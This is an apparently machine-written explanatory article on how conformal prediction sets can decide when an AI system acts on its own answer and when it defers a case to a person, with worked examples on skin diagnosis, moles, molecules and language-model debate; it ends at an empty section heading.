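# Conformal prediction sets as a trigger for abstention and deferral in AI systems

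## How a prediction set is built and how its size can trigger deferral

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's scores into a set of candidate answers. The set contains the right answer at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90% or 95%. The size of the set varies from case to case, and a system can use it to decide whether to act by itself or pass the case to a person.

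*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a telehealth doctor who looks at a patient's photograph of a skin condition alongside a computer vision model's predictions. Suppose the clinic also lets the software answer some patients without the doctor. For each photograph, the software must then either send the patient the model's top diagnosis or put the photograph in the doctor's queue. A wrong diagnosis can delay treatment for a patient with melanoma, but queueing every photograph would make the software pointless.

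The model gives a probability for each possible diagnosis, but Hullman and colleagues explain that a neural network's raw outputs add up to one without necessarily matching real frequencies. Of the photographs to which the network assigns a 0.9 probability of eczema, well under 90% may actually show it. Conformal prediction leaves these probabilities unchanged. It uses a batch of cases with known answers to check how low a probability the network tends to give the right answer, then sets the threshold for including a diagnosis in the set accordingly.

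A *prediction set* is the set of candidate answers the method returns for one case, and a *singleton* is a set with exactly one answer. The *significance level*, written α (or ε in some papers), is the permitted share of cases whose set misses the right answer, so tightening it means lowering it. *Coverage* is the share of cases whose set contains the right answer, which by design is at least 1−α. *Abstention* means the system does not act on its own answer, and *deferral* is abstention in which a person receives the case.

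The idea of letting a classifier reject cases predates conformal prediction. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the work on it to C. K. Chow, whose 1957 and 1970 papers set out optimal rules for rejecting cases and related the rejection rate to the error rate on the remaining cases. Chow's rule rejects a case when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, and it is optimal if the true probabilities are known.

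Conformal prediction came from a separate line of work that doesn't require knowing them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) cites a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik and a 1999 paper by Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders as the earliest descriptions of the method. In the original "full" version, the user refits the model for every candidate answer to every new case, which is impractical with a large neural network. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced a "split" version that needs only one fit, and practitioners now use it more often.

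### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The method starts from a model that somebody has already trained. It then takes four steps.

1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in the training. These form the *calibration set*.
2. Run the model on each of them and compute a *nonconformity score* for the right answer, a number that measures how badly that answer fits the case according to the model. The simplest choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A right diagnosis with probability 0.9 scores 0.1, and a right diagnosis with probability 0.05 scores 0.95.
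3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The half-brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
4. For a new case, compute the same score for every candidate answer, and put into the prediction set every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

The method uses held-out cases to set the threshold because a model usually fits its own training data too well. Scores from training cases would be too low, so the threshold would be too low and the sets would miss the correct answer more often than the user allowed. The same four steps work with many other nonconformity scores, though the choice of score affects how large the sets are.

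In an invented example, the clinic has 99 calibration photographs, and the model gives a new photograph the five probabilities in the table below. At α = 0.10 the formula gives k = ⌈100 × 0.90⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score, which is 0.70 here. At α = 0.05 the threshold is the 95th smallest score, 0.85.

| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | In the set at α = 0.10 (threshold 0.70) | In the set at α = 0.05 (threshold 0.85) |
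|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 0.62 | 0.38 | yes | yes |
| Psoriasis | 0.21 | 0.79 | no | yes |
| Ringworm | 0.12 | 0.88 | no | no |
| Rosacea | 0.03 | 0.97 | no | no |
| Melanoma | 0.02 | 0.98 | no | no |

The two columns use the same photograph and model but different values of α, the clinic's tolerance for misses. At α = 0.10, the set contains only eczema, so the software sends out "eczema". At α = 0.05, the set also contains psoriasis, so the photograph goes to the doctor.

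A score threshold of 0.70 admits every answer with a probability of at least 0.30, and a threshold of 0.85 admits every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. Lowering α never raises this minimum probability, so it can add answers to a set but never remove one. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) describes the sets for different levels as nested for this reason.

### Why the right answer is in the set often enough

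The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Once the doctor establishes the right diagnosis for the new photograph, that diagnosis can be scored too, which gives n+1 scores, n from the calibration set and one from the new case. *Exchangeability* is the assumption that reordering these n+1 cases would not change their joint distribution. If it holds, the new score's rank is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n+1.

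The chance that the new score lands among the k lowest is therefore k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, that chance is at least 1−α. And a score among the k lowest of the whole group is one that does not exceed the k-th smallest calibration score, which is exactly the condition for entering the set. So the right answer gets in with probability at least 1−α. (Ties between scores can only push the figure up.)

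Without ties, coverage is exactly k/(n+1), as Angelopoulos and colleagues prove, and it exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1). The clinic with 99 photographs gets exactly 90% coverage at α = 0.10.

The "+1" in the formula matters when the calibration set is small. Suppose there are 20 calibration cases and α = 0.05. Without the "+1", a user would take 95% of 20 and pick the 19th smallest score, and the new score would fall at or below it with probability 19/21, or about 90.5%. With the "+1", ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, so the user would pick the largest score and get coverage of 20/21, or about 95.2%.

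The argument holds however good or bad the model is, whatever the shape of the data's distribution, and for small n as well as large. A very poor model still gets 95% coverage, but only by producing large sets.

Exchangeability holds when the cases are independent draws from one fixed source, or when someone picks them at random, without replacement, from a finite pool. It is slightly weaker than independence, but it still rules out many situations. If the calibration photographs all date from winter and the new ones arrive in summer, with different rashes, the order of the cases carries information and the rank argument no longer holds.

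Hullman and colleagues point out that conformal prediction places no restriction on how the training set relates to the calibration set. A clinic can therefore take a model trained on another population and calibrate it on its own patients, as long as the calibration set matches the cases to come.

The 95% is an average over many new cases and over the random choice of calibration cases, and it does not guarantee 95% coverage for any particular patient. A clinic could have 95% coverage overall, with 98% on common rashes and far less on rare ones. Hullman and colleagues find applied papers that mistakenly describe the sets as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty. Shafer and Vovk make the same point with extreme cases. A set that contains every possible answer is certain to be right and an empty set is certain to be wrong, so 95% confidence is no longer reasonable once someone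 has seen such a set.

### How small α can go

When α is below 1/(n+1), the formula requires the (n+1)-th smallest calibration score, which doesn't exist because there are only n scores. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so every set contains every possible answer. Coverage is 100%, but the sets provide no information, and a system that defers on large sets would defer on every input.

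Shafer and Vovk work through a case that sits right on this edge. In 1900 the students of Emanuel Czuber drew balls from an urn and recorded how often a particular ball came up in each batch of 100 draws. The first 19 counts lay between 10 and 22. Assuming nothing except exchangeability, what can one predict about the 20th? Of the twenty counts, each is as likely as any other to lie farthest from their common average, so there is at least a 19 in 20 chance that the new one does not. Worked through, this gives a 95% prediction of 10 to 23, and the actual count was 16. (The calculation uses the full version of the method, which needs no held-out cases, but the ranks work the same way.)

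With 19 calibration cases, the highest coverage that ranks can guarantee without including every diagnosis is 19 in 20. In the split version, α = 0.05 gives k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the largest calibration score. At α = 0.04, k is ⌈19.2⌉ = 20, which exceeds the number of scores, so the threshold is infinite. By the same calculation, a finite threshold requires at least 99 calibration cases at α = 0.01 and at least 999 at α = 0.001. Even with exactly 999 cases, the threshold at α = 0.001 is the largest calibration score, so one mislabelled photograph could put nearly every diagnosis in nearly every set.

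A large enough calibration set is still no guarantee of useful sets. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debate exam questions with ten options each, from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Each model stated a probability for every option, the researchers averaged the three, and they used 1 minus the average as the nonconformity score. Half of the questions in each subject served for calibration. These were the thresholds and average set sizes after the last round of debate, in the easiest subject and the hardest:

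| α | Maths: threshold | Maths: average set size | Law: threshold | Law: average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.126 | 0.98 | 0.984 | 3.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.740 | 1.01 | 0.997 | 6.91 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 (rounded) | 4.03 | 1.00 (rounded) | 9.20 |

In law, at α = 0.01, the average set held more than nine of the ten options because of confident mistakes. Debate concentrated the probability on one option, even on questions where that option was wrong, and the right answer then had a probability near zero and a score near 1. The threshold at this α is the 546th smallest of the 550 calibration scores, so five such questions are enough to push it almost to 1 and let nearly every option in. The group's final answers were right on about 66% of the law questions, so many questions could have had such scores. A model with fewer confident mistakes would have helped, but more calibration questions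 of the same kind would not, because 550 were already enough in principle for an α of about 0.002.

### Acting on singletons and abstaining on the rest

The basic rule is to act when the prediction set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise. *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation* applies this rule to labeling each cell in a biological sample with its type, and proposes that the software label a cell automatically when its set contains a single type. When the set holds, say, three types out of a much longer list, the expert who receives the deferred case can compare just those three.

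Wang and colleagues show that when the score is 1 minus probability, the rule depends only on the probabilities of the top answer and the runner-up. An answer enters the set if its probability is at least 1 minus the threshold. If only the top answer reaches this cutoff, the set is a singleton. If the runner-up also reaches it, the set holds at least two answers, and if no answer does, the set is empty. In the skin example, the top answer's probability stayed at 0.62, but lowering the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.15 added psoriasis, at 0.21, to the set, so the photograph went to the doctor.

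The rule can lead to a *missed error*, where the system acts and is wrong, or a *false abstention*, where it abstains although its top answer was right. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 photographs, and the software answers 600, 30 of them wrongly, and defers 400, of which it would have got 250 right. The *deferral rate* is 40%, with 250 false abstentions. The 30 missed errors are 3% of all cases (the *joint error rate*) and 5% of the cases on which the system acted (the *acted-on error rate*). Patients who receive an automatic answer will care about the 5%. The significance level limits misses across all cases, which is different from limiting the error rate among singletons.

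Sets with several answers and sets with none both lead to abstention, but they can have different causes. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call the first *ambiguity rejection* and the second *novelty rejection*. When a set has several answers, the system cannot confidently tell them apart, perhaps because the classes overlap or because some training labels were wrong. When a set is empty, no answer fits well enough, which suggests a rare kind of input or a change in the data since training.

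Shafer and Vovk's tutorial builds prediction sets to tell two species of iris apart by sepal length alone, given 24 labelled plants. The 25th plant has a sepal length of 6.8, the longest in the sample. Shafer and Vovk provisionally assign it to each species in turn, score all 25 plants by how far they are from others of their own species, and compute a *p-value*, the share of the 25 scores that are at least as large as the new plant's. A species enters the set if its p-value is greater than α. *Versicolor*, the right answer, gets 0.32 and *setosa* gets 0.08, so the set contains both species if α is below 0.08, only *versicolor* if α is at least 0.08 but below 0.32, and neither if α is 0.32 or more.

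At α = 1/3 the set is therefore empty. At α = 0.08 it contains only *versicolor*, and at α = 0.05 it contains both species. As α decreased, a system following the singleton rule would abstain, then act, then abstain again, so a stricter α does not always produce more deferrals. If α starts high enough to leave some sets empty, lowering it first turns some of those sets into singletons.

Shafer and Vovk call the largest p-value, 0.32 here, the *credibility* of the prediction and advise reporting it to guard against overconfidence on unusual cases. This flower was unusual in the narrow sense that no other plant in the sample had its exact sepal length, while two-thirds of the plants shared theirs with at least one other.

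They repeated the exercise on 1,000 random samples of 25 plants at α = 0.08, this time scoring each plant by its distance from the average of its species. This produced 474 singletons, 477 sets with both species and 49 empty sets. The right species was missing from 82 sets, close to the permitted 80. A cautious system would have abstained on the 49 empty sets, so only the other 33, which were singletons with the wrong species, could have misled anyone.

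An empty set means that the prediction's credibility is below α. *Conformal Predictors for Compound Activity Prediction* (2016), a study of predicting whether chemical compounds are active, attributes low credibility to either a training set that is not a random sample or a new object that is not representative of it. When all the data come independently from the same distribution, the chance of a credibility below α is less than α, so a share of empty sets well above α is a sign that something has changed. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) also recommends scepticism towards low-credibility predictions. But it adds that if α is 0.2 and 20% of the sets are empty, the empty sets account for all the expected misses, and most of the other predictions are probably right. This would be rare in practice.

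When the score is 1 minus the model's probability, an empty set doesn't necessarily mean that the input is novel. In the maths results of Wang and colleagues, the threshold at α = 0.10 was 0.126, so an answer needed a probability of at least 0.874 to enter the set. Two answers cannot both have a probability that high, so every set held one answer or none, and the average size of 0.98 means that about 2% of the sets were empty. Those questions need not have been unusual. The models were right on about 94% of the maths questions, but the user had permitted misses on 10%, so the probability required for inclusion rose and some sets were left empty. A question with the probability split evenly between two options would also have produced an empty set, although it is clearly ambiguous rather than novel. A novel input can also produce a set with one answer. In the clinic's example, if the model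 gives "eczema" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph of a carpet, the set contains only "eczema", because this score depends only on the model's probabilities.

Wang and colleagues treat the two kinds of abstention differently. If the set contains several answers, they send the case to a person with those answers as a shortlist. If the set is empty, they send the case to a full manual review, which is reasonable whatever the cause, since the reviewer has no shortlist to work from and must consider every option.

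## What the mathematics guarantees about the cases a system acts on

When a clinic sets α at 0.05, coverage does not guarantee that 95% of its software's automatic answers are right, because most or all of the permitted misses can fall on the photographs that the software answers by itself.

### Where the misses fall

Suppose the software only has to sort photographs of moles into "benign" and "malignant". A set with both answers always contains the right one, and an empty set never does. Any other miss must be a singleton with the wrong answer. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn this into a formula for σ, the share of singletons that are wrong. The overall miss rate is

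α = 1 × P(empty) + σ × P(singleton) + 0 × P(both),

which rearranges to

σ = (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton).

If a system acts only on singletons, σ is its error rate on the cases it acts on. Suppose software run on 1,000 moles at α = 0.05 returns 250 singletons, 750 sets with both answers and no empty sets. Suppose also that 5% of the 1,000 sets, or 50, miss the correct answer. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so all 50 misses are singletons, and the software is wrong on 20% of the cases it acts on.

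Shafer and Vovk's iris experiment also had two possible answers, so we can use it to check the formula. At α = 0.08, the experiment produced 49 empty sets and 474 singletons out of 1,000. The formula gives an expected error rate among the singletons of (0.08 − 0.049) / 0.474, or about 6.5%. The actual rate was 7.0%.

Prediction sets can have 95% coverage even when the actions based on them are right only half the time. For example, a program could ignore the photograph, give "benign" a random probability between 0 and 1, and give "malignant" the rest. With many calibration cases, the threshold at α = 0.05 is about 0.95, so an answer enters the set if its probability is at least 0.05. The set includes both answers on 90% of the photographs. On the other 10%, it includes only one, so the program acts on that answer and is wrong half the time. The set therefore contains the right answer on 95%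 of the photographs, as the user asked. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces the share of photographs the program acts on to 2%, but it still gets half of those wrong.

With more than two possible answers, a set of two or three can also miss. Some of the permitted misses then fall on deferred cases, which leaves fewer for the singletons, and the formula becomes an upper bound:

σ ≤ (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton).

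The skin clinic's software described earlier answered 600 of 1,000 photographs, with an acted-on error rate of 5%. If α was 0.05 and every deferred set held several diagnoses, the bound on that rate is 0.05 / 0.6, or 8.3%. The bound is higher than the actual 5% because 20 of the 50 permitted misses were in the deferred sets. The clinic can't tell from the sets alone how the misses divide, so it can rely only on the 8.3%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove their results only for two labels, and suggest handling more by building a separate model for each label against all the others.

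What coverage does limit is the joint error rate. Every wrong action is a miss, and misses make up at most a share α of all cases, so wrong actions do too. To get the acted-on error rate, one divides by the share of cases on which the system acts, and the result can be much larger. At α = 0.05, these are the worst outcomes that coverage allows for 1,000 cases:

| Cases acted on | Wrong actions, at most | Joint error rate, at most | Acted-on error rate, at most |
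|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| 600 | 50 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 250 | 50 | 5% | 20% |
| 100 | 50 | 5% | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 5% | 100% |

The more cautiously the system defers, the less coverage alone says about its acted-on error rate.

### Error-reject curves

Lowering α makes the numerator of the formula smaller but usually also reduces the number of singletons, so the effect on σ depends on the model and the data. A user can consult an *error-reject curve* when choosing α. The curve plots the acted-on error rate against the share of cases the system rejects, with one point for each α.

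With two labels, drawing the curve doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because σ can be estimated by counting sets. If n predictions include e empty sets and s singletons, the estimate is (nα − e)/s. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues find that it is noisy at large α, where many sets are empty and few are singletons.

They drew curves for three datasets with two labels each. On qsar-biodeg, a set of 1,055 chemical compounds, they started from 100 training examples, predicted 200 more, and repeated this 100 times with reshuffled data. The score for a candidate label was the distance to the nearest compound with that label. Whatever the value of α, at most about 40% of the sets were singletons, so the system had to reject at least about 60% of the compounds. The choice of score probably contributed to this, because it ignores how close a compound is to compounds with the other label.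 A compound in a crowded region can therefore fit both labels, and an isolated one can fit neither.

The qsar-biodeg curve also bends back on itself, because the rejection rate rises again once α is large enough to leave many prediction sets empty, as with the irises. Two values of α can therefore give the same rejection rate but different error rates, and the smaller α is better because its error rate is lower.

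Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues trained a random forest on 500 emails from spambase, a collection of 4,601, then calibrated it on another 500 and predicted 100, repeating this 1,000 times. A user could reach very low error rates on this dataset, but perhaps only by rejecting an unacceptable share of the emails. They used the third dataset, 20,640 records of Californian housing, to imitate a system in regular use, which predicted one batch at a time, then received the correct labels and added them to its training data. The error rates on these curves come from the estimate (nα − e)/s, so the curves illustrate the formula but are not an independent test of it.

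A 2016 paper by Linusson and colleagues and a 2019 paper by Bortolussi and colleagues had already applied the same formula to split conformal prediction with a fixed calibration set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that the formula is exact only in an idealised setting, where the method breaks ties at random and receives the right answer to each case before the next one arrives. With one fixed calibration set, the miss rate is not exactly α, so the formula is approximately correct only when that set is large.

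### One calibration set instead of the average over many

A clinic normally collects its calibration photographs once and then uses the same threshold for months. If those photographs happen to be unusually easy, the threshold will be too low, and coverage will stay below target until the clinic recalibrates. This doesn't violate the usual guarantee, which averages coverage over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn.

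Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the cases are independent draws from one source and no scores tie, the long-run coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k, where the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores. With 99 photographs and α = 0.10, k is 90, and the distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The clinic then has roughly a 6% chance of getting coverage below 85%. With 999 photographs, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

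A shortfall in coverage raises the error rate more among the cases a system acts on than among all cases. In the example with 250 singletons among 1,000 moles, a miss rate of 7% instead of 5% would mean 70 wrong singletons instead of 50. If the number of singletons stayed the same, the error rate among them would rise from 20% to 28%.

The remedy is to run the method at a stricter level α′, chosen from the Beta distribution so that coverage falls below 1−α with only a small probability δ. For 99 photographs, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the clinic has to use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. This is the same threshold as for α = 0.05, which sent the eczema photograph in the earlier example to the doctor, so the extra assurance leads to more deferrals. With 999 photographs, an α′ of about 0.085 is enough, and the increase in deferrals is smaller.

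Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use a simpler correction, α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n). It is blunter. For 999 photographs it gives 0.061, and for 99 photographs it gives a negative number, so no useful threshold exists. Once the sets use the stricter level, σ is at most (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton) with probability at least 1−δ, where the two shares are those at the stricter level. (The formula printed in their paper has α′ in the numerator, but their derivation supports only α.)

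These corrections require independent cases, not merely exchangeable ones, and they apply to the split version of the method. For the full version, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with probability close to α, the training data are such that every future prediction set misses the right answer. Nobody would choose such an artificial score in practice, but its existence rules out a general guarantee for the full version.

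### A rare class behind a good average

Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs show melanoma. If the prediction sets omit the correct diagnosis for all 20 melanomas and for 30 of the other 980 cases, coverage is exactly 95%. If each of the 20 melanoma sets contains only "eczema", the software reports eczema to 20 people who have melanoma. The average guarantee allows this, and it is a plausible failure for a model that has seen few melanomas and gives them low probabilities.

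The opposite failure, where the system predicts the rare class and is usually wrong, occurred in real data. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) used a deep learning model to screen molecules for activity against an HIV target. Only 3% of the molecules were active. Each prediction set could be empty, contain "active" alone, or contain both "active" and "inactive", and they picked the molecules whose set contained "active" alone. Coverage was almost exactly on target at every level, but about 80% of the picked molecules were inactive at 90% coverage, and more than 35% were inactive at 99% coverage.

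A better model could not have fixed the result at 90% coverage, which means 100 misses per 1,000 molecules. No set was empty, so each miss was an inactive molecule whose set contained only "active". Only 30 molecules per 1,000 are active, so at most 30 picks could be right. With 100 wrong picks, at least 77% of all picks had to be wrong. At 99% coverage, the same calculation gives ten misses and at least 25% of picks wrong. Coverage stayed on target because most of the other sets contained both labels and could not miss.

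*Class-conditional* coverage addresses the melanoma problem. The user splits the calibration set by correct diagnosis and computes a separate threshold for each one. A new prediction set then includes "melanoma" if its score is no higher than the threshold from the melanoma photographs, and the same rule applies to every other diagnosis. The rank argument works within each class, so at most 5% of melanoma patients get a set without "melanoma", however rare they are. The user can also choose a lower α for melanoma than for eczema.

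Angelopoulos and colleagues note that setting a separate threshold for each class requires roughly 1/α calibration examples per class, because a class with fewer has an infinite threshold and enters every set. At α = 0.05 the clinic needs at least 19 melanomas, which means about 950 photographs if 2% of cases are melanomas. At α = 0.01 it needs 99 melanomas and about 4,950 photographs. Until it has enough, every set includes "melanoma", so no set can contain "eczema" alone and the software can't send out any reassuring answers. That may be the right behaviour for a dangerous disease, but it removes most of the benefit of automation.

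Class-conditional coverage also leaves the HIV problem largely unsolved. It limits the share of inactive molecules whose set omits "inactive", but the chemist wants to know what share of the picked molecules are inactive. With α = 0.05 for both classes and no empty sets, about 48 of the 970 inactive molecules in every 1,000 would still get a set containing only "active". At most 30 active molecules would get that set, so at least 60% of the picks would be wrong.

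Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also give their formula for each class, σ = (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton), with the probabilities taken within the class. The clinic can't count the empty sets and singletons for each class, because it doesn't know which class each new case belongs to. Linusson and colleagues assumed that no sets were empty, which gives a conservative figure. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest using the frequencies in the training data instead.

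The difficulty disappears for groups that the user can identify from the case, such as groups defined by age or sex. The user fixes the groups in advance and computes a threshold for each. Coverage then holds within each group, though Hullman and colleagues note that this takes more data. Their example is predicting Alzheimer's disease, which is about twice as common in women as in men. A hospital can count the empty sets and singletons among its female patients and estimate the acted-on error rate for women directly.

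Even if nobody knows in advance which group will do badly, the user can guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of patients by running the ordinary method at α = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Misses are then at most 0.1% of all cases, so even if they all fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of that group. This crude solution needs at least 999 calibration cases to give a finite threshold, and the sets are likely to be large for everyone. Angelopoulos and colleagues call it trivial, since it doesn't identify which cases are hard.

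### Why no method can cover every individual input

If each group contained only one possible input, the guarantee would be 95% coverage for photographs exactly like a given patient's, which is probably what many patients think a 95% guarantee means. Separate thresholds can achieve this when there are only a few distinct inputs and each appears many times. But no two photographs are identical, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in this case no method can provide such a guarantee without assumptions about the data and still be useful.

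The proof slightly alters the distribution of cases. It works for any photograph and any wrong answer, such as a photograph of obvious eczema and the answer "melanoma". In the altered distribution, one case in a billion is exactly this photograph, and the right answer for it is melanoma. A method that guarantees 95% coverage for every input under every distribution must cover this case too, so under the altered distribution its set for the photograph must contain "melanoma" with probability at least 95%.

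But the calibration data provide almost no information about which world the clinic is in. With 1,000 calibration cases, the chance that the special photograph is among them is at most one in a million. The method therefore produces nearly the same sets in both worlds, so in the ordinary world it must include "melanoma" for this obvious case of eczema with probability at least 95% minus one in a million. Making the special photograph rarer shrinks the subtracted term toward zero. Since the photograph and the answer were arbitrary, the set for any photograph must include each possible answer with probability at least 95%.

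A procedure does just as well if it ignores the data and returns all possible answers 95% of the time and an empty set the other 5%. If each of two answers is missing from the set with probability at most 5%, both are present with probability at least 90%. A system that follows the singleton rule would therefore have to defer at least 90% of the time, even on the easiest photographs. The theorem applies to simple distributions as well as difficult ones, because the method has to work without information about which kind produced the data.

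### Guarantees for selected cases

A system that acts on some cases and defers the rest needs a coverage guarantee only for the cases it selects. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove one by applying the selection rule to the calibration cases as well. Suppose the clinic considers automatic answers only where the model's top probability is at least 0.9. It discards the calibration photographs that fail this test, computes the threshold from the rest, and gets at least 95% coverage among new photographs that pass. The proof requires a selection rule that does not depend on the order of the cases, so that the selected cases are still exchangeable with each other.

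Selecting singletons is harder because the rule treats old and new cases differently. Whether a new photograph yields a singleton depends on a threshold computed from the calibration photographs. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) solves this by hypothetically swapping each calibration photograph with the new one, which is given a provisional answer. If the rule would then select the calibration photograph, that photograph joins a *reference set*. A new threshold computed from this set gives at least 1−α coverage among selected cases, provided the original data are exchangeable. When no scores tie, coverage exceeds 1−α by at most the average of 1/(r+1), where r is the size of the reference set. A rule that selects few cases leaves a small reference set, so its results tend to be coarser.

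Jin and Ren tested the method on hospital records, predicting how many days patients would spend in intensive care. They had 3,000 calibration patients and 2,000 test patients, and selected those whose preliminary prediction interval was at most five days wide. This imitates a hospital that uses narrow predictions and sends wide ones to a person. The ordinary intervals could fall short of their stated coverage for these patients. The recalibrated intervals reached it but were wider.

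Selection can lower or raise coverage, depending on the score used to build the sets. In experiments on the HIV data, Jin and Ren selected the molecules with the highest predicted activity. For these molecules, ordinary sets contained the true label too rarely when the score used one label's probability, but too often when it added up the label probabilities from the most likely downwards. With the second score, coverage fell short for the molecules with the lowest predictions instead.

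The longer intervals point to a problem for a system that must give one answer. Of the 250 singletons, 50 were wrong. Suppose the reference set looks the same. For 95% coverage, its threshold must be the 239th smallest of 250 scores. Only 200 right answers had scores below the old threshold, so the new one must be higher, and some of the selected moles now have both answers in their sets. If only 60 still have one answer, the error rate among them could again be 20%, because coverage permits misses on 5% of the 250, about 12 cases, and all 12 could be among the 60. The new guarantee applies to the sets for all the selected cases, and acting only on those that remain singletons is a further selection.

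Jin and Candès's method directly controls the error among selected cases. They describe using it, for example, to filter out low-risk patients automatically and leave the others to a person, while limiting the share of high-risk patients among those filtered out. For the moles, the software gives each new photograph a p-value. In Jin and Ren's version, it counts the malignant calibration moles that look at least as benign as the new one, adds one, and divides by n+1. A small p-value means that few malignant calibration moles looked that benign.

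The software then sorts the p-values of the whole batch and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once. If the clinic will accept 5% malignant moles among those it clears, the procedure finds the largest number k such that the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k divided by the batch size. In a batch of 100, it can clear 40 moles if the 40th smallest p-value is at most 0.02. The reasoning is similar to the division in the table above. The probability that a mole is malignant and has a p-value of at most 0.02 is no more than 0.02, so a batch of 100 contains at most two such moles on average, which is 5% of the 40 cleared.

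On the HIV data, this procedure kept the share of picks that were wrong almost exactly at the chosen level. Jin and Candès compared it with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of test cases and uses the result as the α for ordinary prediction sets. The Bonferroni version found far fewer of the active molecules. With 1,000 molecules and a permitted error of 20%, its α would be 0.0002, which requires at least 4,999 calibration cases.

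Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, extend this kind of guarantee to sets. The user defines which sets count as informative, for instance those that are small enough, and two procedures, InfoSP and InfoSCOP, return only those. Both procedures limit the *false coverage rate*, the expected share of returned sets that miss the right answer. If only singletons count as informative, this is the acted-on error rate within a batch, averaged over batches, where a batch with no singletons counts as zero. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, start from the policy that would be optimal if the true probabilities were known and adjust it so the limit holds for finite samples.

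Batch size matters for a system that handles cases as they arrive. Jin and Ren point out that with a single new case, the false coverage rate is the probability that the system selects the case and its prediction set misses the true outcome. Any ordinary conformal set already keeps this joint error rate below α.

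## Measuring efficiency: average set size and the rate of deferral

Two methods can have equal coverage but send very different numbers of cases to a person. Suppose the skin clinic tries two nonconformity scores on 100 photographs, with five possible diagnoses. The first score produces 100 sets of two diagnoses. The second produces 75 singletons and 25 sets with all five diagnoses. Both scores give an average set size of two, but a system that acts only on singletons would defer all 100 photographs with the first score and 25 with the second.

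Researchers call a method *efficient* if its sets are small at a given coverage. One measure is the *expected set size*, E|C(X)|, where C(X) is the set for a case X. A user estimates it by averaging set sizes over test cases. Another is the *probability of a set larger than one*, P(|C(X)| > 1). The singleton rule defers every case whose set is empty or larger than one, so its deferral rate is this probability plus the probability of an empty set.

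### When the two measures disagree

With only two labels and no empty sets, the average size is 1 plus the deferral rate, so methods rank in the same order on both measures. With three or more labels, the rankings can differ. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2016) compares ten measures of efficiency and gives a small example. Every case looks the same, and the right label is A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. The user wants 80% coverage.

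The smallest sets that achieve 80% coverage always contain two labels, A and B, so the system defers every case. It could instead return A alone 40% of the time and all three labels the other 60%. Coverage would still be 80%, because A is correct half the time and the full set always contains the correct label. The average size would rise from 2 to 2.2, but the deferral rate would fall from 100% to 60%.

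However, the alternative, which automates more cases, turns every miss into a wrong action, and the system is wrong on half the cases it acts on. With the sets of two, the system never acts wrongly because every miss falls on a deferred case.

Vovk and colleagues prefer measures such as average set size, on which scoring labels by their true probabilities always gives the best result. They object that counting only the sets with more than one label encourages a method to ignore even large differences between the less likely labels. This matters if the doctor uses the set as a shortlist, but much less if the doctor starts afresh. They also count an empty set as better than a singleton because it warns that a case is unusual, but in a clinic each empty set adds a photograph to the doctor's queue.

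### Least ambiguous sets

If the model's probabilities are correct, using the same probability cutoff for every case minimises average set size for a given coverage. Each added label makes a set one label larger and raises its chance of containing the correct label by the added label's probability. Adding the most probable labels first, across all cases, therefore reaches 95% coverage with the fewest labels. The probability of the last label added is the cutoff.

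Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) prove this in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* and call the resulting sets *least ambiguous*. The clinic's original score, 1 minus the probability, produces sets of this form. If the probabilities are wrong, another score may give smaller sets.

Sadinle and colleagues suggest two remedies for the empty sets that a single cutoff can leave. The simpler one fills each empty set with the answer of an ordinary classifier. A deferral system then acts on the cases where no answer reached the cutoff, instead of abstaining. The joint error rate stays within α, because adding labels can't create a miss, but the acted-on error rate may rise. The second remedy gradually lowers the cutoffs until no set is empty, while adding as few labels as possible. Some of the empty sets then become sets with several labels, which still go to the doctor.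 Sadinle and colleagues recommend this second remedy when finding the ambiguous cases is important.

### Cumulative scores: APS and RAPS

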